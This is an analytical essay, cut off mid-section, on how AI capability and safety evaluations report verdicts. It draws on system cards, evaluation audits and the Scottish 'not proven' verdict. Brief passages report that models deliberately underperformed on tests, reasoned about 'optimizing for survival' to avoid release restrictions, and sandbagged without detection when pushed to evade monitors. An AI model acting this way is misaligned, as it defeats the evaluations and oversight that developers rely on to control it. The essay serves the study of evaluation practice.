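A safety verdict can also depend on which answers the test allows. Bronder (2026) studied this in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, using a text adventure game whose software can check whether the quest has a solution. A language model, GLM-5.2, explores on a limited budget and can end the game by declaring a verdict. A second model translates its free text into the moves and verdicts that the game accepts. Because the game ends automatically when the quest is completed, any declaration that it is complete is false.

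At first the game accepted only two verdicts, "complete" and "unreachable", and 38 of 40 games ended with one of them. Bronder then added "incomplete" and ran the same four game worlds again, ten times each. Only 7 of these 40 games ended with "complete" or "unreachable", while 28 ended with "incomplete" and 5 ran out of budget. Someone who saw only the two-verdict results might have concluded that the model habitually makes claims it can't support.

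Besides adding the verdict, Bronder told the translating model to choose the weaker claim when the player's meaning was unclear. The new verdict can never count as wrong in this game, so the player may have chosen it because it was safe, not because it had judged its evidence well.

Telling the player how to win also mattered. Bronder added one sentence explaining that only a particular move completes the quest and that declaring it complete does nothing. False verdicts fell from 18 of 59 games to none of 58, which suggests that many of the earlier ones came from misunderstanding the rules. But most players now spent their budget checking possible answers, so only 10 games reached a verdict, compared with 43 before. As a share of games that reached a verdict, false verdicts fell from 18 of 43 to none of 10. With only 10 verdicts, the underlying rate of false verdicts could still be as high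 as about 26%.

In one game the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the translating model recorded this, with 75% confidence, as a declaration that the quest was complete. That verdict is unsound because it doesn't follow from what the player wrote. The verdicts in the two-answer version could be sound and still misrepresent the model's honesty.

Bronder tested one player model in one game and doesn't expect the same effect sizes elsewhere. He recommends that evaluators allow a weaker answer, try disclosing the success criterion, report how many runs reached a verdict, and repeat each setup at least ten times. Repetition matters because, in three of the four original game worlds, no single outcome occurred in eight or more of ten runs.

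### Compliance records as evidence

Records of real use involve no simulation and no test for a model to recognise, but they may not support comparisons between systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can be true of records collected for regulators even when they are accurate, using self-driving cars as its example.

Companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report their mileage and their "disengagements", when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. The state's motor vehicle department says it didn't design these reports for comparing companies, which choose their own vehicles, routes and test conditions. A company that tests on difficult streets may report more disengagements than a rival with a worse system. Federal crash reports don't include the number of miles driven. If one company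 reports 10 crashes and another reports 20, but the first company's cars drove one million miles and the second's drove four million, the second has half the crash rate. Differences in roads or weather could reverse the comparison again.

Lin and colleagues treat studies that include mileage as stronger evidence. One such study compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with crash rates for human drivers. Its conclusion still depends on matching the roads and driving conditions, and Waymo, which has an interest in the result, supplied the mileage. Even that distance is far too short to assess the rarest outcomes. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher.

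The paper proposes an "evaluation contract", a statement that evaluators write before interpreting the records. It specifies the capability being evaluated, the number of opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how events get into the records, and who controls the data. Lin and colleagues offer this as a concept and haven't tested whether it prevents mistakes. They also leave open how well it would work outside driving.

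How events get into the records would matter a great deal for a language model with safeguards such as classifiers. Suppose a company reports only completed attacks and has none to report after a million uses. If it missed none, that is good evidence that the product as a whole rarely causes such attacks in that kind of use. But the model may have attempted thousands that the classifiers blocked, and a customer who gets access without the classifiers would need to know about those.

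## What published evaluation reports disclose

Most people can't test a model themselves, so they depend on what its developer or an outside evaluator publishes. A reader can ask four questions about such a report:

1. Did the evaluator give the verdict together with its protocol?
2. Did she also give a separate capability estimate?
3. Did she explain any difference between the two?
4. Did the developer state what it decided as a result?

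METR answers the first three questions well in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives three time horizons and a separate overall judgement. OpenAI was responsible for answering the fourth.

### A precautionary verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote, "We do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold", but it applied the safeguards for that level because it couldn't rule the capability out.

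OpenAI based its verdict on three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the company's threshold on all of them. The first uses professional hacking puzzles. The second, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model can break into web applications. The third, Cyber Range, has 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks. OpenAI describes the limits of each test, such as the absence of defenders in Cyber Range who might notice and interrupt an attack. It therefore calls success on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability.

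OpenAI gives the number of attempts and the scoring rule for each test, so readers can work out what some of the results mean. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass a scenario 81% of the time, so a pass doesn't show that the model is reliable. A model that fails may still have some ability, because 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 17%.

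The text doesn't give the threshold scores, however, so the change of verdict is hard to assess. OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wasn't consistent enough to count as High. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to test consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. The rise on Cyber Range from 8 scenarios to 12 is better evidence of progress, but a reader can't tell which of the two results changed the verdict.

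Some of the evidence points the other way. The security company Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI reports this result without explaining how much weight it gave the failure, and it states no probability that the model really has High capability. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 90% chance. Both might justify the same safeguards, but a company deciding how urgently to improve its defences would treat them very differently.

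Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework". Altman states that the model has reached this level of capability, whereas in the system card OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule this out.

### Refusals and verdicts of inability

The score in a published chart may also differ from the one a developer uses to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the same system card, OpenAI explains that models refused some biology questions or gave only a safe partial answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking did this 30% of the time on one test, which lowered its score in the chart. OpenAI counts these responses as successes when it makes its threshold decision. If the chart counts them as wrong answers, the score used for the decision is 30 percentage points higher.

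This rule gives an upper bound on what the model could have scored, since the model might have got some of the unanswered questions wrong if it had tried them. The rule is a sensible precaution against a false fail, and OpenAI explains the reason for it. A chart of the scores with and without the rule would have shown how much it changes the result.

OpenAI is more definite about AI self-improvement. It says the test results let it "rule out" High capability, which it defines as matching a strong mid-career research engineer. It names two tests, one on changes to a large internal codebase and one on 20 real problems that had each delayed an OpenAI project by at least a day.

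A verdict that a model lacks an ability needs more support than a precautionary one because it is false if the tests failed to bring out the ability. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology and chemistry questions. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. This finding doesn't show that the model did the same on the research tests, but OpenAI doesn't discuss the possibility where it gives its verdict.

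In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Treating the model as having reached CB-1 can be justified as a precaution even if it falls short of the threshold. The conclusion that it has not reached CB-2 has no such margin for error, so its reliability depends on how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the capability.

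A developer can also add a forecast to a negative verdict. In late 2025 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of High in cybersecurity but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". With the verdict alone, readers would have had less warning of the change in February.

### How the verdict on GPT-6 Astra changed

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity requires much more than its High level. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

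In July 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical level because, in testing, the model was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not "rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It defined the threshold and listed OpenAI's decisions, including stricter security and a pause in any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, but it named no tests and gave no scores. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before and called the evaluations preliminary, so the document was more an early warning than an evaluation report.

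On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the warning with a definite conclusion: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because of possible contamination, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws.

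Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This result is much closer to the definition of Critical than a benchmark score is, but the definition refers to many systems, and OpenAI describes only these examples. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the experts guided the model. Astra could plausibly do the same to many other systems without help, but that is an inference from a few successes.

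OpenAI specifies some of the conditions of its claim. It says Astra can do this "with the right tools and access", and that the benchmark results came from Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, rather than the ordinary product, so a customer with the ordinary version should expect weaker results. OpenAI's release plan also reflects this difference, because it planned a general release but at first limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

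OpenAI answered the fourth question all three times, and its answers to the first improved between August and September. It never gave a capability estimate with a stated uncertainty, even in August, when it knew least and an estimate would have been most useful.

A published report can also change. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" to its discussion of Astra's behaviour. On 22 September, it corrected the model's health scores because it had configured the earlier tests wrongly. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol but doesn't include the warning. Anyone who quotes such a report should give the date of the version they used.

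The overview discloses that, when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This hardly affects the Critical verdict, since a model can't fake a working attack by underperforming, but it would weaken any claim that a model like Astra can't do something.

### Reporting a test result beside an estimate

OpenAI has come closer to giving two separate statements in its tests of disallowed content. These tests measure propensity, not capability, but the same format would work for either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI published results on deliberately difficult prompts and a forecast of how often the model would break its rules in ordinary use. It made the forecast by having the new model rewrite the last reply in each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations.

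The two methods gave different results. On difficult prompts about sexual content, Sol's replies were acceptable 94.8% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 94.4%. The forecast for ordinary use was a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the results on difficult prompts gave no sign of this. The forecast rise is weak evidence of a real change, since OpenAI looked at several categories without correcting for the number of comparisons.

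OpenAI also checked the forecasting method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's real use. The typical error was a factor of 1.2. OpenAI couldn't check the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release because it had since changed its method.

For capabilities, the GPT-5.6 card shows how scores change with the amount of reasoning a model does. The curve shows whether the score was still rising at the highest setting, in which case a failure is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task. It doesn't estimate the model's best performance.

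### What rules and guidance ask for

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories agree to elicit a model's capabilities well enough to match what realistic attackers could achieve, and to guard against models that underperform on purpose. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that their tests understated the model's capabilities.

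Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how it made the decision and what would make its reasons no longer hold. The report covers the fourth question thoroughly, and the safety margin partly covers the second and third. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

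NIST's guidance on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, has a narrower purpose. The January 2026 draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, share test details and qualify their claims. An evaluator who followed it would answer the first question well. Qualifying a claim can keep readers from overinterpreting a score, but it doesn't tell them what the model could do under better conditions.

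STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, developers should describe the test, the elicitation, the model's results and the human results used for comparison. They should also explain how the results informed their decision and which results would have changed their conclusion.

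If OpenAI had followed that last request in the GPT-5.3-Codex card and stated beforehand which scores would keep the model below High, readers could have seen how close the result was. STREAM also asks developers what further gains they expect from better elicitation, which is close to asking for an estimate of the elicitation gap. A developer can follow the standard without giving a number for that gap.

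### How academic papers report their tests

Doctors, lawyers and officials may learn about AI from academic papers more often than from developers' system cards. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used a language model to extract which models each paper tested and how its authors described the results.

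They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. They measured the gap with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

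The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume one, normally 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowered the median from 10.45 points to 3.83, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was 3.52. Those papers may be better than average in other ways, but their lower median is a reason not to treat 10.45 as precise.

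Vague model names add to the uncertainty. The audit classified the best model in 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 as GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of these papers named such a model. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

Many papers also left out settings that can change the result. Among full texts about models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Among those about models that can use tools, only 5.6% stated whether the model had access to tools. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. Reporting had improved by 2026, but the share doing so was still only 3%.

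Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how the effects of such settings could compound. If nine of them each reduced a model's remaining performance by a tenth, the model would keep only 39% of its original performance. Real settings interact, so this figure is not an estimate for any paper.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. For example, a paper may correctly report that GPT-4o mini failed at a diagnostic task without tools, while its abstract gives doctors the impression that AI can't diagnose patients.

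Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the tests, so their audit doesn't show how often such an impression is wrong, or how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better settings. They warn that a tested model's distance from the frontier doesn't measure how far a paper's conclusions are from the truth. The best model may also fail a task that an older one failed, and a paper that tested the best available model may still be wrong about it if the prompt was poor.

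Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions about AI test more outdated models than papers with positive ones. They had predicted such a gap, which would be expected if outdated models explained most of the negative findings. The estimated difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20.

The audit probably found only about 60% of the relevant papers in two of the main subject areas. Two people who checked a sample agreed less often than planned on which model was the main one. Under the study's rules, the work should then have stopped until the procedure was revised and retested. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose this and report several later checks. The findings about missing dates and settings are probably the most secure, because they don't depend on how anyone ranks the models.

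### Two checklists

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make papers easier to interpret. They propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items: the exact model version, the level of model its claims are about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification has a different rule, requiring the model version and the test date, and they haven't yet reconciled the two rules.

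Jo and Wilson, who argue that every evaluation assumes some theory of capability, ask for different information. Their four-item Evaluation Card is mainly about how to interpret the score.

| | VERSIO-AI | Evaluation Card |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Model version, date, reasoning mode, tools, harness, prompts, sampling and number of runs | Which conditions the evaluator held fixed and which she averaged over |
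| Meaning of the result | Whether the claim is about the best models, models in practical use or one tier, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence | What a higher score means and which skills the tasks require |
| Check on the conclusion | Comparison with people or other systems | Whether the result holds under other theories of capability |
| Separate capability estimate | Not among the 13 items | Not required |
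| Decision taken | Not among the 13 items | Not required |

VERSIO-AI would help most with the first question, because another researcher could use the answers to repeat the test. It would also have prevented much of the guesswork in the audit. The Evaluation Card comes closer to answering the second question, since an evaluator who chooses item response theory has to estimate an ability behind the score. But an evaluator who defines capability as the average score can complete the card by reporting only that average.

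Jo and Wilson anticipate the objection that benchmarks are practical tools for quick comparisons and don't need a theory. They reply that even a quick comparison assumes that some differences matter and others are noise, and that evaluators can state those assumptions without slowing down. Their reply seems right for a test that stays within one team. Stating the assumptions matters more when other people reuse the score, as when people compared Astra's and Sol's results from different harnesses.

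In the invented 20-task test, the evaluator with the plain harness could complete both checklists honestly. She would name the harness, state that she held it fixed and explain that her score is an average over the tasks. For Jo and Wilson's robustness check, she would analyse the same answers under another theory, but she would not have to run the model in another harness. Her readers would learn how the model scored 40%, but not that it could score 65%.

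## Whether to report the verdict and the capability estimate separately

The evaluator with the plain harness could tell her readers about the 65% by adding a capability estimate to her verdict. The case for making this normal practice has five premises:

1. A verdict and a capability estimate answer different questions.
2. Readers often take a verdict for an estimate.
3. Some decisions depend on the verdict and others on the estimate.
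4. Evaluators know things about the gap between a result and a capability that don't appear in the verdict.
5. Giving both statements costs less than the errors it prevents.

If all five are true, evaluators should usually report both.

### The premises and their weak points

The verdict records whether the model reached the threshold under the protocol, while the estimate gives how likely the target claim is to be true. Laudan's *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?* (2010) draws a similar distinction for trials. Because an acquittal can mean anything from proven innocence to very likely guilt, Laudan compares the courts to a furniture shop clerk whose customer wants the dimensions of a chair. The clerk asks how wide the customer's door is, measures the chair in a back room and reports only that it will fit through.

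A good protocol can make a separate capability estimate almost unnecessary. If a hospital tests the exact product it will use on a sample of its own cases, the score already seems to be the best estimate available, and the report can say so in one sentence. But most readers of a published verdict will use the model in other harnesses and with other budgets, so the score doesn't measure how well the model will work for them.

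There is good evidence that readers confuse verdicts with capability estimates. About half of the abstracts in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit drew conclusions about AI in general from tests of particular models. Evaluators should word their verdicts more precisely, for example by writing "did not reach 50% in this harness" instead of "failed". This might take less work than adding a capability estimate, and it avoids the risk of publishing a wrong one. But it doesn't give readers who have to make a decision anything better to use than the verdict. They will probably rely on it, even though they know less about the test than the evaluator does.

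Whether a reader needs the verdict or the estimate depends on the decision. If a contract requires a score of 50% under an agreed protocol, the supplier and the customer need the verdict, because they agreed on that test and not on anyone's opinion of the model. A company deciding whether to add safeguards needs the estimate. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 million, and releasing a capable model without them would cause an average of $10 million of harm, all of which they would prevent. If p is the probability that the model is capable, the safeguards are worth their cost when

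p × $10 million > $1 million

or when p is above 10%. In the earlier Bayes calculation, a fail left a 23% probability that the model had the ability, so this company should add the safeguards despite the fail. A customer who would gain $100,000 from a capable model and lose $200,000 on an incapable one should buy only if p is above two-thirds. At 23%, he shouldn't.

Evaluators could instead run a separate test for each decision and report each verdict. Where a company can afford them, separate tests give better evidence than an estimate from a single test. But users will try more harnesses and budgets than anyone can test. Epoch AI's extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra raised the cost of testing more than tenfold and still covered only a few budgets and harness variations.

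Laudan argues for reporting more than a verdict because many jurors probably form a view about whether the defendant did it, as well as judging whether the proof reaches a threshold. An evaluator often knows even more than a juror. She may have read the run records, noticed that the harness lost the model's notes, and counted how many prompts she tried before she stopped.

The philosopher Daniel Wodak raised three problems with this in a comment on *'Not Guilty'* (2016), Laudan's shorter version of the argument. Jurors see only the evidence the court admits, so even a sincere belief in innocence may be a poor guide to the truth. Wodak also worried that racial prejudice would affect a "not proven" verdict more than a conviction, because "not proven" has no legal consequence, and that a defendant would have no realistic way to appeal it. Evaluations could have similar problems. Evaluators may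 favour a model their employer built, and a casual opinion at the end of a report may get less scrutiny than a score.

Laudan answered that courts should allow appeals against every kind of acquittal. An evaluator can run more tests when the evidence is limited. She can also sign her capability estimate and publish her reasons so that others can contest it. If she didn't publish them, Wodak's worry about bias would fully apply to her estimate.

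The premise about cost is the least certain. If the extra work costs $5,000 and a wrong decision costs $1 million, separate reporting pays for itself if it prevents a wrong decision in more than one report in 200. But it may also cause wrong decisions. A reader might trust a poor estimate over a sound verdict, or an evaluator who can soften a fail afterwards might take less care over the test. To find out whether separate reporting prevents more wrong decisions than it causes, researchers would have to present the same results in both forms and compare readers' decisions. The closest evidence comes from courts that allowed more than two verdicts.

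### Laudan's four verdicts

Courts have not always been limited to two verdicts. Many courts in early modern Europe could convict a defendant on "semi-proof" and give him a lighter sentence. Semi-proof could be, for example, one reliable witness and some physical evidence where the law normally required two witnesses. *Three-Verdict Problem* cites work on graded verdicts in medieval Europe and in Italy as late as the twentieth century.

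Laudan sketched a system with four:

| Verdict | Who has to prove it, and how strongly | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | The prosecution, beyond a reasonable doubt | Possible prison sentence |
| Probably guilty | The prosecution, as more likely than not | Unsupervised probation, and a possible retrial if new evidence appears |
| Probably innocent | Nobody; this is the default | No record of the arrest or trial |
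| Innocent | The defendant, if he asks for this verdict, by clear and convincing evidence | No record, and the state pays his costs |

Jurors would first decide whether the defendant probably committed the crime. If they thought so, they would then decide whether the prosecution had proved it beyond a reasonable doubt. They would never have to apply more than two standards in one case.

Laudan also showed that such thresholds can be derived from how bad each possible error is. With two verdicts, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. For his own system, Laudan chose illustrative weights for the errors, with the same ten-to-one ratio, and got thresholds of 96% for guilty and 50% for probably guilty. A defendant would count as innocent if the probability was below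 33%. He called the scheme "a shot in the dark" and didn't recommend that any country adopt it.

A verdict of "probably guilty" is the hardest part to accept, because the state would penalise people without proving their guilt. A company that adds safeguards to a model on similar evidence loses money and time, which is much easier to justify. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex on roughly this basis.

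In Laudan's scheme, each verdict also has its own consequence. An evaluator could likewise state which decision the capability estimate is for, such as whether to order a further test. This would give her a reason to take the estimate seriously, which would partly answer Wodak.

### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

Until the end of 2025, Scottish courts could acquit a defendant as "not guilty" or "not proven", with the same legal effect. *Beyond doubt* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2025) calls the existence of two acquittal verdicts a historical accident. In the seventeenth century, Scottish juries began to declare only whether individual facts were proven or not proven. In 1728 they regained the right to find a defendant not guilty, but they also kept using "not proven".

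No statute or court defined the difference between "not proven" and "not guilty". Laudan quotes an appeal judgment that it is "highly dangerous" for a judge even to try to explain the difference to a jury. Laudan guesses that "not proven" meant the jury thought the defendant was probably guilty but had a reasonable doubt.

He then used this guess to estimate how often juries acquit guilty people. In *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent* (2015), he noted that 71% of Scottish homicide acquittals in the mid-2000s were "not proven", and inferred that jurors had believed about seven in ten of those acquitted were probably guilty. A year later he cited newer figures of 27% for murder and 35% for rape, and put the rate of false acquittals between one in four and one in three. Because "not proven" has no definition, nobody can tell whether the gap between these estimates comes from changes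 in the cases or in how juries used the phrase.

The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019) gives some idea of what jurors meant by "not proven". Researchers ran 64 mock juries on finely balanced cases and let 32 of them return that verdict. Of those 32, 26 acquitted, 24 of them with "not proven". Jurors agreed most clearly that the verdict suits a defendant who is probably guilty when the evidence falls short, which supports Laudan's guess. But some chose it because they couldn't decide between two competing accounts, and some wrongly believed it allowed a retrial.

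In theory, a second kind of acquittal should not affect how often juries convict. *Abolishing the "not proven" verdict* (University of Glasgow School of Law, 2015) explains that jurors should first decide whether the prosecution has proved its case, and only then choose between the two acquittals. In the mock trials, however, jurors were less likely to favour a guilty verdict when "not proven" was available, even before they discussed the evidence. The difference was statistically significant for the assault case but not for the rape case.

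Laudan had cited an earlier experiment with mock juries that found no such effect. The effect in the Scottish study may also be larger than it would be in ordinary trials, where the evidence is often less evenly balanced. Lorimer, in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform*, reports that the law reform group JUSTICE Scotland didn't think the findings should be the basis for changing the system.

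Chalmers and colleagues point out that even if "not proven" did reduce convictions, the experiment can't show whether it protected the innocent or freed the guilty. They also found that some mock jurors used the verdict as a compromise to end deliberations early.

The Scottish Parliament abolished the not proven verdict in the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, with effect for new trials from 1 January 2026. In *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the Scottish Government explained that people widely misunderstood the verdict and that no statute defined it. It also argued that the verdict denied closure to complainers (the people who report the crime) and left a stigma on the accused.

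The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) defends the old three-verdict system as a safeguard against miscarriages of justice. The Scottish Parliament abolished the third verdict and, partly to meet this concern, added a safety margin to the threshold for conviction by raising the required majority from 8 of the 15 jurors to 10. According to the BBC's *Why was Scotland's not proven verdict abolished?*, prosecutors fear that the new majority will make convictions harder to get.

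Much of the trouble in Scotland came from the missing definition, which isn't a problem for a capability estimate that gives a claim and its probability. The effect on the jurors' first decision is more worrying for evaluators, but they can largely avoid it by settling the verdict before anyone writes the estimate. This is easy when a program does the scoring. A person who marks borderline answers should finish marking before considering what else the model might be able to do.

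The Scottish debate also bears on what to call a verdict. Ross, in *The truth behind the campaign against 'not proven'*, argues that "not guilty" can imply that a complainer lied, when the jury found only that the proof fell short. Treating a failed evaluation as proof that a model lacks a capability is much the same mistake. Some reformers wanted to keep "not proven" and pair it with "proven". Holyrood's *Majority of legal profession would support move to proven/not proven verdict* describes a survey in which lawyers agreed more about what "proven" would mean than about what any existing verdict means.

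Chalmers and colleagues opposed this change because juries do more than assess proof. For example, they may have to judge whether a defendant used reasonable force in self-defense. Evaluators who compare a score with a threshold make no such judgment, so "threshold reached" and "threshold not reached" would fully describe their verdicts.

### Objections to publishing an estimate

An auditor can check a verdict against the run records, but no record will show whether an 80% probability was correct. If the model later proves unable to do the work, the evaluator can say she allowed a 20% chance of that. This is a good excuse for one miss, but not for a long series of them. Suppose she publishes 20 estimates of 80% on unrelated claims, and later tests show that only 10 of the claims were true. If her probabilities were right, the chance of 10 or fewer being true would be about 0.3%.

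Smaller errors are harder to detect. If 14 of the 20 claims were true, she might be overconfident or merely unlucky, because even with correct probabilities, 14 or fewer would be true about 20% of the time. Estimates that a model lacks an ability are harder still to check, since later failures may only reflect weak elicitation. The objection therefore justifies giving an estimate less authority than a verdict and asking the evaluator to state in advance what evidence would change her mind.

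A more serious objection is that a developer could use an estimate to explain away an unwelcome result. A company whose model passes a test of dangerous capability could blame contamination, estimate that the model lacks the capability, and skip the safeguards. It could also blame the harness when its model fails a commercial benchmark, and advertise a higher estimate. The explanation might be true, as OpenAI's was when it criticised the ARC-AGI-3 harness, but the company has an incentive to look only for explanations that help it.

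The remedy is to leave the consequences of the verdict in place. If a pass requires safeguards, they should stay despite a lower estimate until a new test, under a protocol fixed beforehand, gives a different verdict. A higher estimate after a fail may justify adding safeguards at once. This rule will sometimes make a company pay for safeguards it doesn't need, but only until the retest. Where possible, someone outside the company should write the estimate. Developers already explain away bad results in blog posts and interviews, and a signed estimate in the report would at least give readers an independent view to compare with theirs.

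Separate reporting can keep the one clear line that regulators might say a rule needs, by attaching the legal duty to the verdict alone. A company has to know whether a law applies to it, and a probability of 40% doesn't settle that. Scotland's justice secretary, Angela Constance, made a similar point when she praised guilty and not guilty as "unambiguous and clear" in the Scottish Government's announcement.

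The awkward case is a model that fails a test of dangerous capability but that the evaluator thinks is 80% likely to have the capability. A regulator who reads this can hardly do nothing. The rule could include a second provision for such cases, for example requiring a new test in a better harness whenever the estimate is above 20%. If the evaluator had reported only the verdict, the danger would be the same, but the regulator wouldn't know about it.

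Reporting two numbers also makes selective quotation easier, and there is good evidence for this objection. People compared GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores from different harnesses despite ARC Prize's labels, partly because both scores were percentages on the same scale. An evaluator can make such comparisons harder by reporting the verdict as a count, such as 8 of 20 tasks, and the estimate as the probability of a stated claim. Someone determined to mislead could still quote only the number that suits them, but they could also mislead with a single verdict by leaving out its conditions.

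A figure for "true capability" suggests more precision than anyone has. If an evaluator writes that a model's true capability is 63%, readers may take this for a measurement, although another evaluator could reasonably have written 50% or 75%. Evaluators should avoid the phrase, name the conditions, round the number and give a range. If even a range would be misleading, they should write that the evidence doesn't support an estimate. METR came close to this with GPT-5.6 Sol, when it endorsed none of its three time horizons but still gave an overall judgement in words.

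### Five ways to report the same result

An evaluator who wants to convey more than a bare verdict has other options besides a second statement. In the 20-task test, the model's 8 solved tasks could lead to any of these reports:

| Form | What the evaluator would report | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Fail | Hides near misses and weak tests |
| Safety margin in the threshold | Pass, with the threshold lowered from 10 tasks to 6 | More incapable models pass |
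| Third verdict | Inconclusive | Covers most results in a small test |
| Interval | A long-run success rate of 19% to 64% in this harness | Leaves out the effect of the harness |
| Two statements | Fail, but probably able to solve half of such tasks in a better harness | Relies on the evaluator's judgement |

A safety margin suits tests in which missing a dangerous ability is the worse error. Suppose a capable model has a long-run success rate of only 40% in the plain harness. Lowering the threshold from 10 tasks to 6 raises its chance of passing from 24% to 87%. But it also raises the chance from 5% to 58% for a model that solves 30% of such tasks in every harness. The margin must also be set before the test by guessing the size of the elicitation gap, and readers can't tell from the verdict whether it was large enough.

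The evaluator could add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results whose 95% interval includes the 50% threshold. With 20 tasks, a model would need at least 15 successes to pass and would fail only with 5 or fewer. A model with a long-run success rate of 40% would get an inconclusive result 87% of the time, and one with a rate of 65% would get one 75% of the time. The two evaluators with different harnesses would no longer contradict each other, since 8 and 13 successes are both inconclusive, but their readers would learn very little. The verdict would be more useful with several hundred tasks. The evaluator must set the rule beforehand. Otherwise, she could use "inconclusive" to avoid a difficult decision, as some of the mock jurors used "not proven".

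An interval gives more information than any of the three verdicts and requires little judgement, but it accounts only for random variation. A very narrow interval from the plain harness could convince a reader that the model couldn't reach 65%.

For a compliance check, it is usually enough to report the verdict and the protocol. The parties have agreed on the test, and an outside opinion about other harnesses would only cause disputes. If the rule exists to prevent harm, whoever writes it should build a safety margin into the threshold, as Scotland did with its jury majority.

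A company deciding whether to release a model needs both the verdict and the capability estimate, because it has to consider conditions that the evaluator didn't test. It can combine the two with a safety margin, so that a borderline score leads to safeguards even before anyone writes an estimate.

For a scientific comparison, researchers should test all the models under the same protocol and report an interval for the difference between their scores, along with the results for each task. They need a separate capability estimate only if they want to claim that one model is more capable than another in general, and not only in the harness they used.

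### A specimen report

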